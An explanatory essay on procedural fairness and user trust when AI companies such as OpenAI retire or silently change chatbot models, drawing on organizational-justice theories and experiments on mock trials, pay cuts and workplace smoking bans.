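# Procedural fairness and public trust when AI labs change or withdraw models

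## How labs change models, and what counts as a fair procedure

AI companies can change or withdraw the model behind a chatbot for every user at once. Procedural fairness is how fairly people think a decision was made and carried out, whatever the decision was. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mainly in courts, policing and workplaces. They have found that people care about process even when the result goes against them, which MacCoun (2005) calls the fair process effect. Whether the effect extends to people who use AI models is a much newer question.

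In late November 2026, users of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT learned that OpenAI would remove the model on December 23. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT only in July. The new default, GPT-6.2 Sol, was already rolling out. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of the older model called its replacement inferior. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) described protests on X over the loss of a favorite model.

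### What a provider can change, and what users can see

A chatbot consists of a trained model and the software around it, and the provider can change either. Any change that affects how the model responds to users is a behavior-changing update, whether or not the model's name changes. Anyone who opens the product can see some of these updates, but others are noticeable only in the model's answers.

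Users can easily notice a new default model because the name on the screen changes. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users when it launched the model in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Retirement, the removal of a model so that users can no longer choose it, is also hard to miss, though users can misread it. It often follows a period of legacy access, during which users (usually paying ones) can still pick the older model from a menu. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, both by then available only to paying users. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so users who returned to an old conversation got a different model. In June, a user found GPT-5.2 missing from ChatGPT after reading that it would shut down on August 10. In a forum post titled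 *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, the user asked whether the date applied only to developers and called the matter "a trust and continuity issue." The date did come from OpenAI's list for developers, who build their own software on its models through a programming interface (API).

Retraining a model under the same name is much harder to notice. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, training it to detect signs of emotional distress more accurately. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A user who does not read the release notes can detect such a change only from the model's replies, which already vary when the same question is repeated.

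A provider can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and users could partly offset the change by choosing another tone in their settings. From outside, a change to the system prompt looks just like retraining.

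Numerical settings are even less visible to users. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light levels because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also reduced the time at the Extended level, which users select when they want more reasoning. It restored that level on February 4. For 25 days, users who selected Extended got less reasoning than before, although the label had not changed.

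Safety filters are separate checks that can block a message or halt a conversation. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monitoring introduced with GPT-6 Astra, which was released to developers in September 2026. The monitoring looks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. Users will notice if their conversation stops, but if a filter becomes slightly stricter, they see only a few more interruptions and cannot tell whether the filter changed or their request was unusual.

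Routing means automatically sending some messages to a different model from the one the user selected. OpenAI has routed conversations that show acute distress. It also uses routing to manage load. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that was not in their menu. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, so users can detect routing if they suspect it and ask.

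Finally, a provider can roll back an update by restoring the earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Users therefore experienced two changes within a week under the same model name. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that users typically cannot observe the configurations that determine a model's output, so they have to infer changes from the results. Some complaints about silent changes are therefore mistaken, and some real changes draw no complaints.

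### Why developers get fixed versions

Developers can often choose a dated snapshot, a version of a model frozen on a given day, and they get longer warnings than ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice for API retirements at six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, including the chat ones. Preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and it emails customers who are actively using the model. ChatGPT users got 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 15 for GPT-4o, whose removal set off the best-known dispute of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 stayed in the API after leaving ChatGPT.

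OpenAI says it gives long notice because customers need time to evaluate replacements, test their applications and migrate. A program that sends fixed instructions and requires answers in a certain form can fail when a new model phrases its answers differently, whereas a person in a chat can rephrase. Money is probably a factor too. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Developers pay by the amount of text they process, so an old snapshot earns revenue for as long as they use it, while a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever model answers.

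Developers often cannot get a fixed, dated snapshot of the model that ChatGPT users talk to. OpenAI offers it to them as "chat-latest", updates it regularly, and recommends other models for production use. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a researcher asked for a snapshot of GPT-5's chat model so that its behavior would not change after the publication of results. Wu found that the last snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, although OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT after that. Once a version without a snapshot is gone, nobody outside the company can put the same questions to the old and new models to check whether the users who complained were right.

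### Four judgments about one decision

A person who loses GPT-5.6 can judge the decision in four ways, and the answers may differ. Outcome favorability is how good or bad the result is for that person. A novelist whose drafts get worse will call it bad. Distributive fairness concerns how benefits and burdens fall across people. When OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, Enterprise customers kept it six days longer than others. Procedural fairness concerns how the company reached and carried out the decision. The fourth judgment is whether the company informed people honestly and treated them with respect. Colquitt's 2012 review of workplace research, *Organizational Justice*, divides this into informational justice (truthful and adequate explanations) and interpersonal justice (politeness and respect), since a notice can be polite but evasive.

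In 1989 Folger and Konovsky published a survey of employees at a manufacturing plant about their most recent pay rise. According to Colquitt, employees' opinions of the procedure better predicted their commitment to the firm and trust in their supervisor, while their opinions of the rise itself better predicted their satisfaction with pay. If users of AI models resemble those employees, a fair procedure would improve their opinion of OpenAI more than their opinion of GPT-6.2.

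People who think a result is unfair tend to think the process was unfair too. Colquitt cites meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier ones) in which the correlation between distributive fairness, which concerns the result, and procedural fairness, which concerns the process, was 0.5 to 0.6. It is therefore hard to tell from a survey taken afterwards which opinion came first.

### Leventhal's six rules

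In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) defines them roughly as follows.

- Consistency is similar treatment across people and over time. OpenAI's 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, announced together, call for a reason that would also fit the next retirement.
- Bias suppression means keeping out favoritism and other outside influences. A provider would break this rule if it let the team promoting a new model decide alone whether the old one was still worth keeping.
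- Accuracy is the capacity to produce decisions of objectively high quality. A provider could try the replacement on the work people did with the old model before setting a date.
- Correctability means that people can get a wrong decision put right, as OpenAI did with the Extended thinking level.
- Representation lets those affected take part in the decision. A provider could ask a model's regular users about its retirement while the date was still open.
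- Ethicality is agreement with general standards of fairness and morality. A provider would not pass off one model's answers as another's.

Bias suppression is a difficult rule for a company to follow. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) restates part of Leventhal's list as carrying out procedures "without self-interest." A judge should have no stake in who wins a case, but an AI company always has a stake in its own product decisions. Anthropic, for example, says in its *Model deprecations* that it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. The company can disclose that interest but cannot remove it.

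Some of the rules matter more than others, and which matter most seems to depend on the setting. Tyler cites four studies in which consistency was the main standard people used. In his own study, he interviewed 652 Chicago residents in 1984 about recent dealings with the police or courts, and consistency was not among the seven things that contributed independently to their sense of fair treatment. Those seven included the authorities' honesty, their effort to be fair, and the chance to present one's side. This may be because drivers stopped by the police rarely know how officers treated other drivers. ChatGPT users can compare more easily because they can read each other's accounts online and remember the last model retirement. Tyler also found that what people meant by fairness depended on the situation and not on who they were, so his rankings may not apply to software.

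Voice, transparency and consistent reasons are the features of a procedure that deserve the closest attention for AI models, because a provider can supply or withhold them without changing the update itself.

Voice is a chance to give the decision-maker one's view before the decision is final. It corresponds to representation, which Leventhal described vaguely. He wanted the concerns of those affected "represented in all phases of the allocation process," and Tyler points out that this could mean control over the final decision or only a chance to present one's case. In most of this research, voice requires only the chance to present one's case. A company that invites comments without intending to consider them is offering pseudo-voice.

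Transparency means telling affected people what is changing, when and why, in a place where they will see it. It is not on Leventhal's list and belongs more with informational justice. Providers most easily fall short on putting the news where people will see it. OpenAI publishes a great deal, but spreads it across its model notes, a separate log of product changes called *ChatGPT release notes*, and two more pages for developers. The user who missed the end of GPT-5.2 had evidently read one of these pages and drawn the wrong conclusion.

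A lab's stated reasons are consistent if they stay the same over time and apply equally to similar cases. OpenAI cited "limited usage" when it retired o3 and GPT-4.5. That reason is consistent if OpenAI also retires other models with equally few users and does not later offer a different explanation. Outsiders can check whether the explanation has changed by reading old announcements, but they would need usage figures to check whether OpenAI treats similar models alike.

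### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

A fair procedure could affect acceptance, trust and legitimacy, which people tend to lump together in everyday speech. Acceptance is going along with a decision one did not choose. Trust is the expectation that the company will act competently and in good faith in the future. Legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that others ought to defer to it. A user might accept the loss of GPT-5.6 because the alternatives are worse, but trust OpenAI less afterward. Another might protest the decision while agreeing that the company was entitled to make it.

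Most of what researchers know about legitimacy concerns public authorities. *Governing Amid Diversity*, for instance, examined how judgments about policymaking affected the legitimacy of the United States Congress. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2018) summarizes Tyler and Trinkner's argument that legitimacy makes people willing to defer to the law, and that without it they experience the law as coercion and respond only to rewards and punishments. A company has no electorate or police. Its claim to decide rests on ownership and a contract, and users may never have considered whether they owe it deference.

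Users can leave, which citizens and litigants mostly cannot. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people have two basic responses when an organization's performance declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which one they choose. Hirschman's "voice" is broader than the term used in procedural research because it includes complaints made after a decision, which are better called protest. Protest can work. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after some paying users objected.

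Wu applies Hirschman's scheme to AI services and stresses how hard it can be to switch. The habits and working methods that someone has built around one model may not transfer to another, even if the other is easy to access. This makes acceptance harder to measure. A user who stays may have accepted the change or may only find it too much trouble to leave, and a user who protests may be more loyal than one who cancels without complaint. Attitudes, protest and departures therefore need separate measures, and a procedure could improve one of them without changing the others.

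A proper test of whether a fairer procedure raises acceptance, and by how much, also has to hold the change itself fixed. Suppose two groups of users lose the same model on the same day and get the same replacement. The provider consults one group beforehand and gives it clear reasons, but sends the other only a bare notice. Any difference in acceptance is then the effect of the procedure. Both groups need the same length of notice, because sixty extra days with a favorite model are themselves a benefit. Similarly, if a consultation wins users continued access, it has changed the outcome, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of the value of being heard.

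## Why a fair procedure might make an unwelcome change acceptable

Suppose OpenAI had asked users of GPT-5.6 for their views before setting a retirement date, read the replies, then removed the model on December 23 anyway and explained why. The users would lose the same thing they are losing now, but psychologists have offered four main reasons why the consultation might make them more willing to accept the loss. A fifth theory, reactance, suggests it would help very little.

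### Influence and respect

The oldest explanation is that people want influence over a decision because it gets them better results. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed this explanation in the 1970s from experiments on disputes. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) describe the experiments in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*. Two people in conflict came before a third party, such as a judge. Either the disputants or the judge controlled how evidence was presented (process control), and either could control the final decision (decision control). People judged a procedure fairer when they had process control, even if the judge alone decided.

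Thibaut and Walker explained this by assuming that people think about the long term. Someone who can present a case will sometimes lose but should do better over many decisions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld add that people expect procedures to last, so a fair one also makes future results more predictable. If that is right, a GPT-5.6 user who plans to keep subscribing would value the consultation as a chance to save the next model, while one who is about to cancel would not care. The benefit should also fade if OpenAI kept holding consultations and users never won anything. Cropanzano and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter even to people who never get the result they want, although they knew of no study that had tested this. In that case, a published timetable of retirements would have some value by itself.

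Thibaut and Walker thought that whether the parties should control the evidence depends on the kind of dispute. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they separated disputes about facts from conflicts of interest, in which people want different shares of something. They would have let a central decision-maker gather the evidence in a purely scientific dispute, but left it to the parties in a legal case. Sevier's own experiments suggest that the public classifies some legal cases differently and regards a "whodunit" murder trial, for example, as mainly a search for the truth.

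Retiring a model can involve a dispute over facts or a conflict of interest. Users might be content to let researchers collect the evidence on whether an old model worsens users' distress. But if the dispute is over whether OpenAI should use its computing power for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.2, fans of the older model would want to argue their own case.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler doubted that self-interest fully explained why people value fair procedures. In their 1988 group-value theory, they proposed that people draw part of their identity and self-respect from the groups they belong to, and infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. People notice whether an authority is neutral, seems trustworthy and recognizes their status. A hearing can therefore be valuable even if it has no chance of changing the decision, though presumably only if the authority appears to listen. If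 Lind and Tyler are right, the GPT-5.6 consultation would help immediately, and a respectful reply could matter as much as any chance of winning.

A fair procedure should help most with users who feel they belong. Cropanzano and colleagues cite studies of layoffs, legal authorities, water conservation and customer service in which people who identified strongly with the group responded as Lind and Tyler expected, while those who identified weakly fitted Thibaut and Walker's account better. A person who posts in OpenAI's forum every day might feel honored by an invitation to comment. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write invoices would more likely ask what the consultation had achieved.

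### Trust and blame

Another possibility is that people use fairness as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust an authority. In *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments*, Van den Bos and Lind (2002) argue that people often have to hand some control to an authority that could exploit them, and seldom know enough to tell whether it will, so they rely on how it has treated them. Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind (2014), in *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens' Reactions*, give the example of a citizen applying for a license or a grant, who rarely knows how the agency handled similar applications but can easily tell whether the official was polite and listened.

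ChatGPT users are in much the same position, because they cannot check how many people still use GPT-5.6 or what it costs to run. The consultation should therefore affect users who have little other evidence about OpenAI more than those who have already made up their minds.

Timing should matter too. People give more weight to what they learn first, and Cropanzano and colleagues note that fairness judgments resist change once formed. In experiments that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, information about a procedure had more effect when people received it before the result than afterward. Explaining a model's withdrawal to users after it has happened may therefore do less good than giving the same explanation a month earlier. In *Trust in Social Institutions*, van den Bos suggests that clear and accessible information about how an institution works can reduce distrust that comes from personal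 uncertainty. For an AI company, that would mean publishing both the retirement dates and how it chooses which models to retire.

Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano emphasize blame. In their fairness theory, people compare what happened with what might have happened. They judge a decision unfair only if they believe that they would have been better off had things gone differently, that the decision-maker could have acted differently, and that the decision-maker should have done so by some moral standard.

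Users of GPT-5.6 can easily answer the "would" question because they were using the model last week. The "could" question is harder. OpenAI can keep an old model running, since it has kept others in its API after removing them from ChatGPT, but it might reply that it lacks the capacity to offer every model to everyone. The "should" question depends on what users think OpenAI owes them. A user who relied on a promise of continued access would have a stronger grievance than one who merely assumed access would continue. If Folger and Cropanzano are right, explaining the decision matters more than asking for comments, because a good explanation can change users' answers to "could" or "should".

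One of the two answers may be more useful to a company than the other. Farthing (2011) tested the theory in two laboratory studies for a master's thesis, *Cognitions and Emotions*. Harm combined with a moral breach had the strongest effects on anger and perceived unfairness, while the decision-maker's freedom to act otherwise had little effect. If that holds more widely, a company would defend itself better by giving a good reason for its choice than by saying it had no choice. Farthing also cites a meta-analysis by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt in which people perceived more injustice after an inadequate explanation than after none.

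### Lost choice

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who believe they are free to do something will resist when someone takes that freedom away. He called the urge to recover it reactance. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) applies the idea to the protests over GPT-4o. Earlier research that Lai reviews found that people who face an open restriction imposed from outside may resist it, look for ways around it or recruit others to their cause. Changes that users can opt into provoke less of this. Lai found that paying customers in particular treated the choice of model as a right.

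Reactance differs from the other explanations because it depends on what a company takes away rather than how it made the decision. The GPT-5.6 consultation would do little to reduce reactance, because the model would disappear from the menu anyway. Legacy access would reduce it more, even for users who seldom chose the older model. A better replacement would not necessarily prevent it, since a user who preferred GPT-6.2 could still resent losing the option.

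People also have to know they have lost something before they feel reactance. A silent update causes none until somebody discovers it, whereas a clear month's notice gives users a month to object. A company therefore has a motive to hide changes. But under van den Bos and Lind's theory it also has a reason to disclose them, because users who discover a hidden change may stop trusting the company.

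### How the result and the procedure combine

A fair procedure does not make the same difference after every result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed findings from 45 independent samples and concluded that procedure generally matters more when people do badly. The pattern can be written as a formula:

*A* = *a* + *bO* + *cP* − *dOP*

Here *A* is acceptance, *O* is how good the outcome is and *P* is how fair the procedure is. *O* and *P* both run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). The constant *a* is acceptance when both are 0. A good outcome adds *b* when the procedure is unfair, and a fair procedure adds *c* when the outcome is bad. Because *d* is greater than zero, the last term makes the two together add less than *b* plus *c*.

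Take the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 4, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2.

| | Unfair procedure (*P* = 0) | Fair procedure (*P* = 1) | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome (*O* = 0) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Good outcome (*O* = 1) | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Fairness adds 3 points for users who lose a model they depend on, but only 1 for users who are pleased with the new one. In general it adds *c* − *dO*. A bad outcome reached fairly still scores lower (4) than a good outcome reached unfairly (5). A fair procedure can fully make up for a bad outcome only if *c* is at least as large as *b*.

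A partial concession can close the gap. Suppose OpenAI consulted users properly and then gave them several months of legacy access, which raised *O* from 0 to 0.5. Acceptance would be 1 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 5, the same as for a perfect outcome with no consultation.

The real values of *b*, *c* and *d* are unknown. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, from theft to job commitment. They also listed in detail only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure, and mentioned in a footnote several that found none. Their review is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it doesn't estimate these values for any setting, including chatbots.

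They considered whether the pattern appeared only because people who got what they wanted were already giving answers near the top of the scale, so a fair procedure couldn't raise them further. In one simulated trial, people who won under an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one question. But scores that high were rare across the studies, and in the same trial the pattern also appeared on questions where the average was as low as 5.25.

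The formula may not hold for very bad outcomes. Under it, fairness helps most when *O* is 0, but Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn that fairness may do little for people whose outcome is bad in absolute terms. They give the example of a company that handles layoffs fairly but offers the people it dismisses little or no severance pay or other practical help. A fair procedure might likewise do little to console a user who feels that a model's retirement has destroyed a companion's identity.

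Distrust can reverse the pattern. In five studies, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that employees who trusted management reacted especially badly when both outcome and procedure were poor, while those who distrusted management reacted especially well when both were good. In the formula, distrust would make *d* negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = −2, a fair procedure raises acceptance from 1 to 2 after a bad outcome and from 3 to 6 after a good one. A fair procedure would then help a distrusted lab least after an unpopular retirement, when the lab most needed help.

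Several theories can explain the interaction, so it does not show which one is right. Thibaut and Walker would expect people to accept a loss today if they think they will win next time. Lind and Tyler could explain the same reaction by the person's secure standing in the group. Brockner and Wiesenfeld argue that the explanations share an assumption that people look for information when something bad or unexpected happens to them. A bad result makes them examine the procedure, and an unfair procedure makes them pay more attention to the result. If so, the effect should weaken as changes become routine. Users who expect a model to be retired every few months may no longer look closely at how the company handled the latest retirement.

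### How an AI company differs from a court

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from courts, public agencies and employers. AI companies differ from them in ways that affect some of the theories more than others.

ChatGPT's users are customers, and a subscription usually matters far less to people's sense of who they are than their country or workplace does. This difference weakens Lind and Tyler's theory most. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that people who are treated unfairly may come to see a relationship as businesslike and then care more about what they get from it. Many subscribers see their relationship with OpenAI that way from the start, which in the formula would mean a large *b* and a small *c*. Some users do become strongly attached, but often to the model, and a respectful letter from the company removing it may not mean much to them. Folger and Cropanzano's "should"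 question also becomes harder to answer. Most people think a judge should hear both sides, but there is no comparable agreement about what a software company owes its subscribers when it withdraws a product.

The control theory applies less well to an AI lab, because the lab has a stake in its own decisions. The third party in Thibaut and Walker's experiments had none, so OpenAI's users have less reason than those disputants to think their arguments will change the result. But employers have a stake in their decisions too, and the samples in Brockner and Wiesenfeld include employees who had gone through layoffs, a pay freeze and a smoking ban. Evidently, a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome can still benefit from being fair.

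The large number of users makes control even less plausible. Van den Bos and colleagues studied a Dutch program in which officials phoned citizens, preferably within ten days, to discuss a complaint or an unfavorable decision. No AI company could do this for every user of a popular model. A person whose comment is one of a hundred thousand has little influence over the result and may not feel heard.

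Van den Bos and Lind's theory applies less well to AI companies because they have rivals. The theory starts from people who have to submit to an authority and worry about exploitation, but a ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude or Gemini. In *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argued that unfair procedures reduce trust in an authority more when it has more power over people. Their field research and a laboratory experiment supported this prediction. Procedure should therefore affect customers' trust in an AI company they can easily leave less than it would affect trust in a court or workplace.

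However, some users can leave more easily than others. Wu points out that working habits may not transfer to another model, and no rival sells GPT-5.6, so OpenAI still has considerable power over users who have built their work around one model. Competition also weakens reactance mainly among users who regard chatbots as interchangeable, since someone who wants one particular model cannot recover the lost choice elsewhere. Lai notes that earlier studies of online platforms found collective protest more likely when leaving was difficult and users had few ways to be heard.

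Finally, users may have no rule to obey when a company withdraws a model. A judge wants the losing party to comply with the ruling, and much of Tyler's work concerns why people obey the law when nobody is watching. When OpenAI retires a model, users can't keep using it, whether or not they accept the decision. The part of Lind and Tyler's theory that links respectful treatment to voluntary cooperation therefore applies less well. Safety restrictions are more like laws, because a user can try to get around a refusal by rewording the request. Believing that the company is entitled to set the limit could affect whether the user does so.

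## Experiments in laboratories and workplaces

In an experiment, unlike in a survey, researchers can give everyone the same bad result and vary only how it comes about. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s with mock trials, pay cuts and a smoking ban. In most cases, they varied either people's chance to speak or the reasons people received.

### Being heard

Thibaut and Walker's experiments were mock trials. In one, which they published with Stephen LaTour and Allan Lind in 1974, students played a business game and then stood trial for spying on a rival team. Some had their own lawyer, who argued against the other team's lawyer before a judge. For others, a single investigator working for the judge presented the evidence on both sides. Students with their own lawyer rated the trial fairer and more satisfying, whether they won or lost.

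In 1978 LaTour published a similar experiment in which 99 male undergraduates played company presidents in a mock trial. Some chose their own lawyer, while others had to share a court-appointed lawyer with their opponent. Winners gave answers close to the maximum of 9 on one question even when the procedure was unfair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that students who shared a lawyer and lost averaged only 1.45 on the same question, and that having their own lawyer raised the losers' scores. But the two procedures differed in more than voice, because only one let students choose who spoke for them. The students also had nothing at stake beyond the game.

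In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they can give their views, even if those views cannot affect the decision. An experimenter set students a target for a scheduling task. One group gave its views before the experimenter fixed the target, another gave them afterward, when the target could no longer change, and a third had no chance to comment. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A greater sense of control explained only part of the difference. This supports Lind and Tyler's view that people value a hearing for its own sake, at least when the decision is minor.

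If OpenAI asked for comments on GPT-5.6 now, with the December 23 date already fixed, its users would be in the same position as the students who spoke too late. They might think slightly better of the procedure, but the experiment did not address whether they would mind the loss any less.

Voice can also make people less satisfied. In an experiment that Robert Folger published in 1977, boys worked for a manager who divided the earnings unfairly. Only some of the boys could tell the manager what they thought of the split. Pay improved from round to round for some boys and stayed low for others. When it stayed low, boys who had a say could end up more dissatisfied than boys who had none. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. Folger and three colleagues reported in 1979 that it appeared when people learned that a coworker also thought the pay unfair. Users of a popular chatbot could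 easily be in a similar position, since they can find people who agree with them within minutes.

Repetition may explain why the two results differ. Lind, Kanfer and Earley asked for opinions once, whereas the boys in Folger's experiment could see that their opinions made no difference in round after round. An AI company that consults people before every model retirement but never changes its plans would put them in a similar position to Folger's boys.

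People may also conclude that nobody meant to listen. In 2012 Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel published a survey on pseudo-voice, the practice of inviting opinions only for show, covering 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organization. Employees who believed their managers did this spoke up less, and where people spoke up less, colleagues had more conflict. The survey cannot show which came first, since people in a quarrelsome team may also be quicker to suspect their managers.

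Employees could misjudge whether a consultation is sincere. A manager who never intends to listen may benefit from it until somebody notices, and a sincere manager may be blamed for a sham. Decision-makers therefore need to show that they have considered what people said. Korsgaard and colleagues tested this in 1995 with 109 managers working in 20 teams. Some team leaders listened actively, took notes and rephrased what members had said, while others did not. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, these signs of attention affected the managers' commitment more when the leader's decision went against their preferences. With millions of users, OpenAI could instead publish the main objections to a model's retirement and answer each one.

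### A pay cut at three factories

The best-known workplace study of explanations, Greenberg's (1990) *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, is about a pay cut. In the late 1980s an American manufacturer lost two large contracts and cut wages by 15 percent for ten weeks at two plants instead of laying anyone off. The company let Greenberg vary the announcement, and he randomly chose which plant would get a full explanation and which a limited one. A third plant, whose work did not depend on the contracts, kept its normal pay.

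At Plant A, the company president met with the workers for about 90 minutes. He told them that the cut would prevent layoffs, that it applied to everyone at the plant including himself, and that he regretted it. He showed charts of the company's cash flow and spent about an hour answering questions. At Plant B, a vice president held a 15-minute meeting. He mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologize, and said he could take one or two questions before catching a plane.

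Greenberg then measured theft as the share of tools, supplies and other inventory that the company could not account for. The staff who counted the inventory did not know what he was testing.

| | Pay during the ten weeks | Announcement | Inventory missing | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | Cut by 15% | Full explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
| Plant B | Cut by 15% | Thin explanation | 8.9% | 12 |
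| Plant C | Unchanged | None needed | 3.7% | 0 |

If theft at Plants A and B would have matched Plant C's without the pay cut, the cut raised theft by 5.2 percentage points at Plant B and 2.0 at Plant A. The increase was therefore about 60 percent smaller at Plant A, where employees received the full explanation. Twelve people resigned from Plant B, nearly a quarter of its workforce. After the company restored normal pay, theft no longer differed significantly among the three plants.

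In questionnaires, workers at Plant A rated their pay about as fair during the cut as before it, yet more inventory went missing. From the questionnaires alone, Greenberg would have concluded that the explanation had removed the problem entirely. An AI company that only surveyed its users after retiring a model could wrongly conclude the same about its own explanation.

Each group contained only one plant, so any other difference between Plant A and Plant B could have produced the result. Greenberg found no significant differences in the workers' age, education or length of service, or in local unemployment, but acknowledged that workers at the two plants might have had different attitudes to stealing. The ten weekly counts from each plant do not solve this problem, because all ten come from the same workforce.

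He also pointed out that the announcements differed in several ways at once. Workers at Plant A got more information, more sympathy and a more senior speaker. They also learned that the cut was saving their jobs and that the president was taking it too, whereas the remarks Greenberg quotes from Plant B mention neither. Those facts change how bad the outcome looks, as well as how fair the procedure was.

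Later studies dealt with some of these problems. In 1993 Greenberg published a laboratory experiment in which 102 undergraduates did clerical work, some for less than fair pay, and could take money they had not earned. He separately varied the quality of the information behind the pay decision and how sensitively the experimenter treated people. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that both affected theft, mainly among the underpaid. Schaubroeck, May and Brown (1994) studied a single plant where a pay freeze had lasted a year. Half of the participants attended workshops about how and why management had imposed it. Among those who did not attend, the people in the most financial difficulty trusted management least, but hardship and trust were unrelated among those who did, which suggests that even a late explanation can help.

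A 1983 laboratory experiment by Folger, Rosenfield and Robinson more closely resembles a model update. Sixty female undergraduates found that the rules of a task had changed to their disadvantage. Half believed they would have done better under the old rules, and half believed they would have done equally badly. Only some got a good explanation for the change. The explanation affected anger and resentment more among those who thought they would have done better under the old rules. It did not have the same effect on how dissatisfied or upset they were. Similarly, a user who preferred GPT-5.6 might stop being angry with OpenAI after reading a good explanation but still miss the model.

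### A smoking ban

A smoking ban resembles a safety restriction on an AI model more closely than a pay cut does. The organization takes away something that some people enjoy or depend on, and gives protecting health as its reason. The burden is also uneven, because nonsmokers give up almost nothing.

Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, studied 732 clerical workers at a financial services company that was introducing a smoking ban. Everyone faced the same ban, but the announcements explained the reasons for it either thoroughly or briefly and, independently, showed either a lot of concern or little concern for how it would affect people personally. This improved on the pay-cut study, in which the plant that got more information also got more sympathy.

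Workers filled in a questionnaire immediately after the announcement of the ban. According to Rodell and Colquitt's *Looking Ahead in Times of Uncertainty* (2009), Greenberg measured acceptance by combining how fair and acceptable people found the ban, how attached they felt to the company, and whether they intended to comply and to stay in their jobs.

Thorough information and expressions of concern each increased acceptance of the smoking ban, and the two together increased it most. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but their acceptance rose the most when the announcement was both thorough and caring. Nonsmokers accepted the ban to the same degree however the company presented it. This matches the pattern in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review that procedure matters most to the people who lose most.

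An average over all the staff would hide much of this. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that heavy smokers are a tenth of the workforce and the best announcement raises their acceptance by two points, while nobody else's changes. The company average rises by only 0.2 points. Similarly, if an AI company restricted a feature that only a small minority used heavily and then surveyed all its users, it could easily conclude that its careful explanation had achieved nothing. To see any effect on the heaviest users, it would have to look at their responses separately.

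Like the smokers, nonsmokers thought it fairer for the company to give thorough information with care, but this did not change how far they accepted the ban. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a measure of acceptance, since a company could improve them among users who never objected to the change.

The announcement may also have left workers' general views on smoking bans unchanged. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that smoking and the style of the announcement interacted only in their effect on acceptance of this company's ban, not on general attitudes toward workplace smoking bans. A heavy smoker could come to tolerate the employer's decision and still dislike such rules as much as before. An AI company should probably hope for no more than this kind of acceptance from users who dislike a safety restriction.

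Greenberg asked workers what they intended to do just after they heard the announcement. A smoker who intends to comply after a considerate speech may feel differently after a month under the ban. The health case for the ban was also unusually strong, and by 1994 anyone who doubted the company could read decades of public research on tobacco. Users who hear that a chatbot encourages delusions or dependence often have to rely on the company's own data, so the same amount of explanation may persuade fewer of them.

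Rodell and Colquitt later studied a smoking ban over a longer period. They surveyed employees at a hospital in the southeastern United States three weeks before it banned smoking everywhere on its grounds and again three months after the ban began. They also asked a family member or close friend of each employee how much the employee supported the ban, so that the answer did not depend only on what the employee wanted to report. They had complete data for 113 people.

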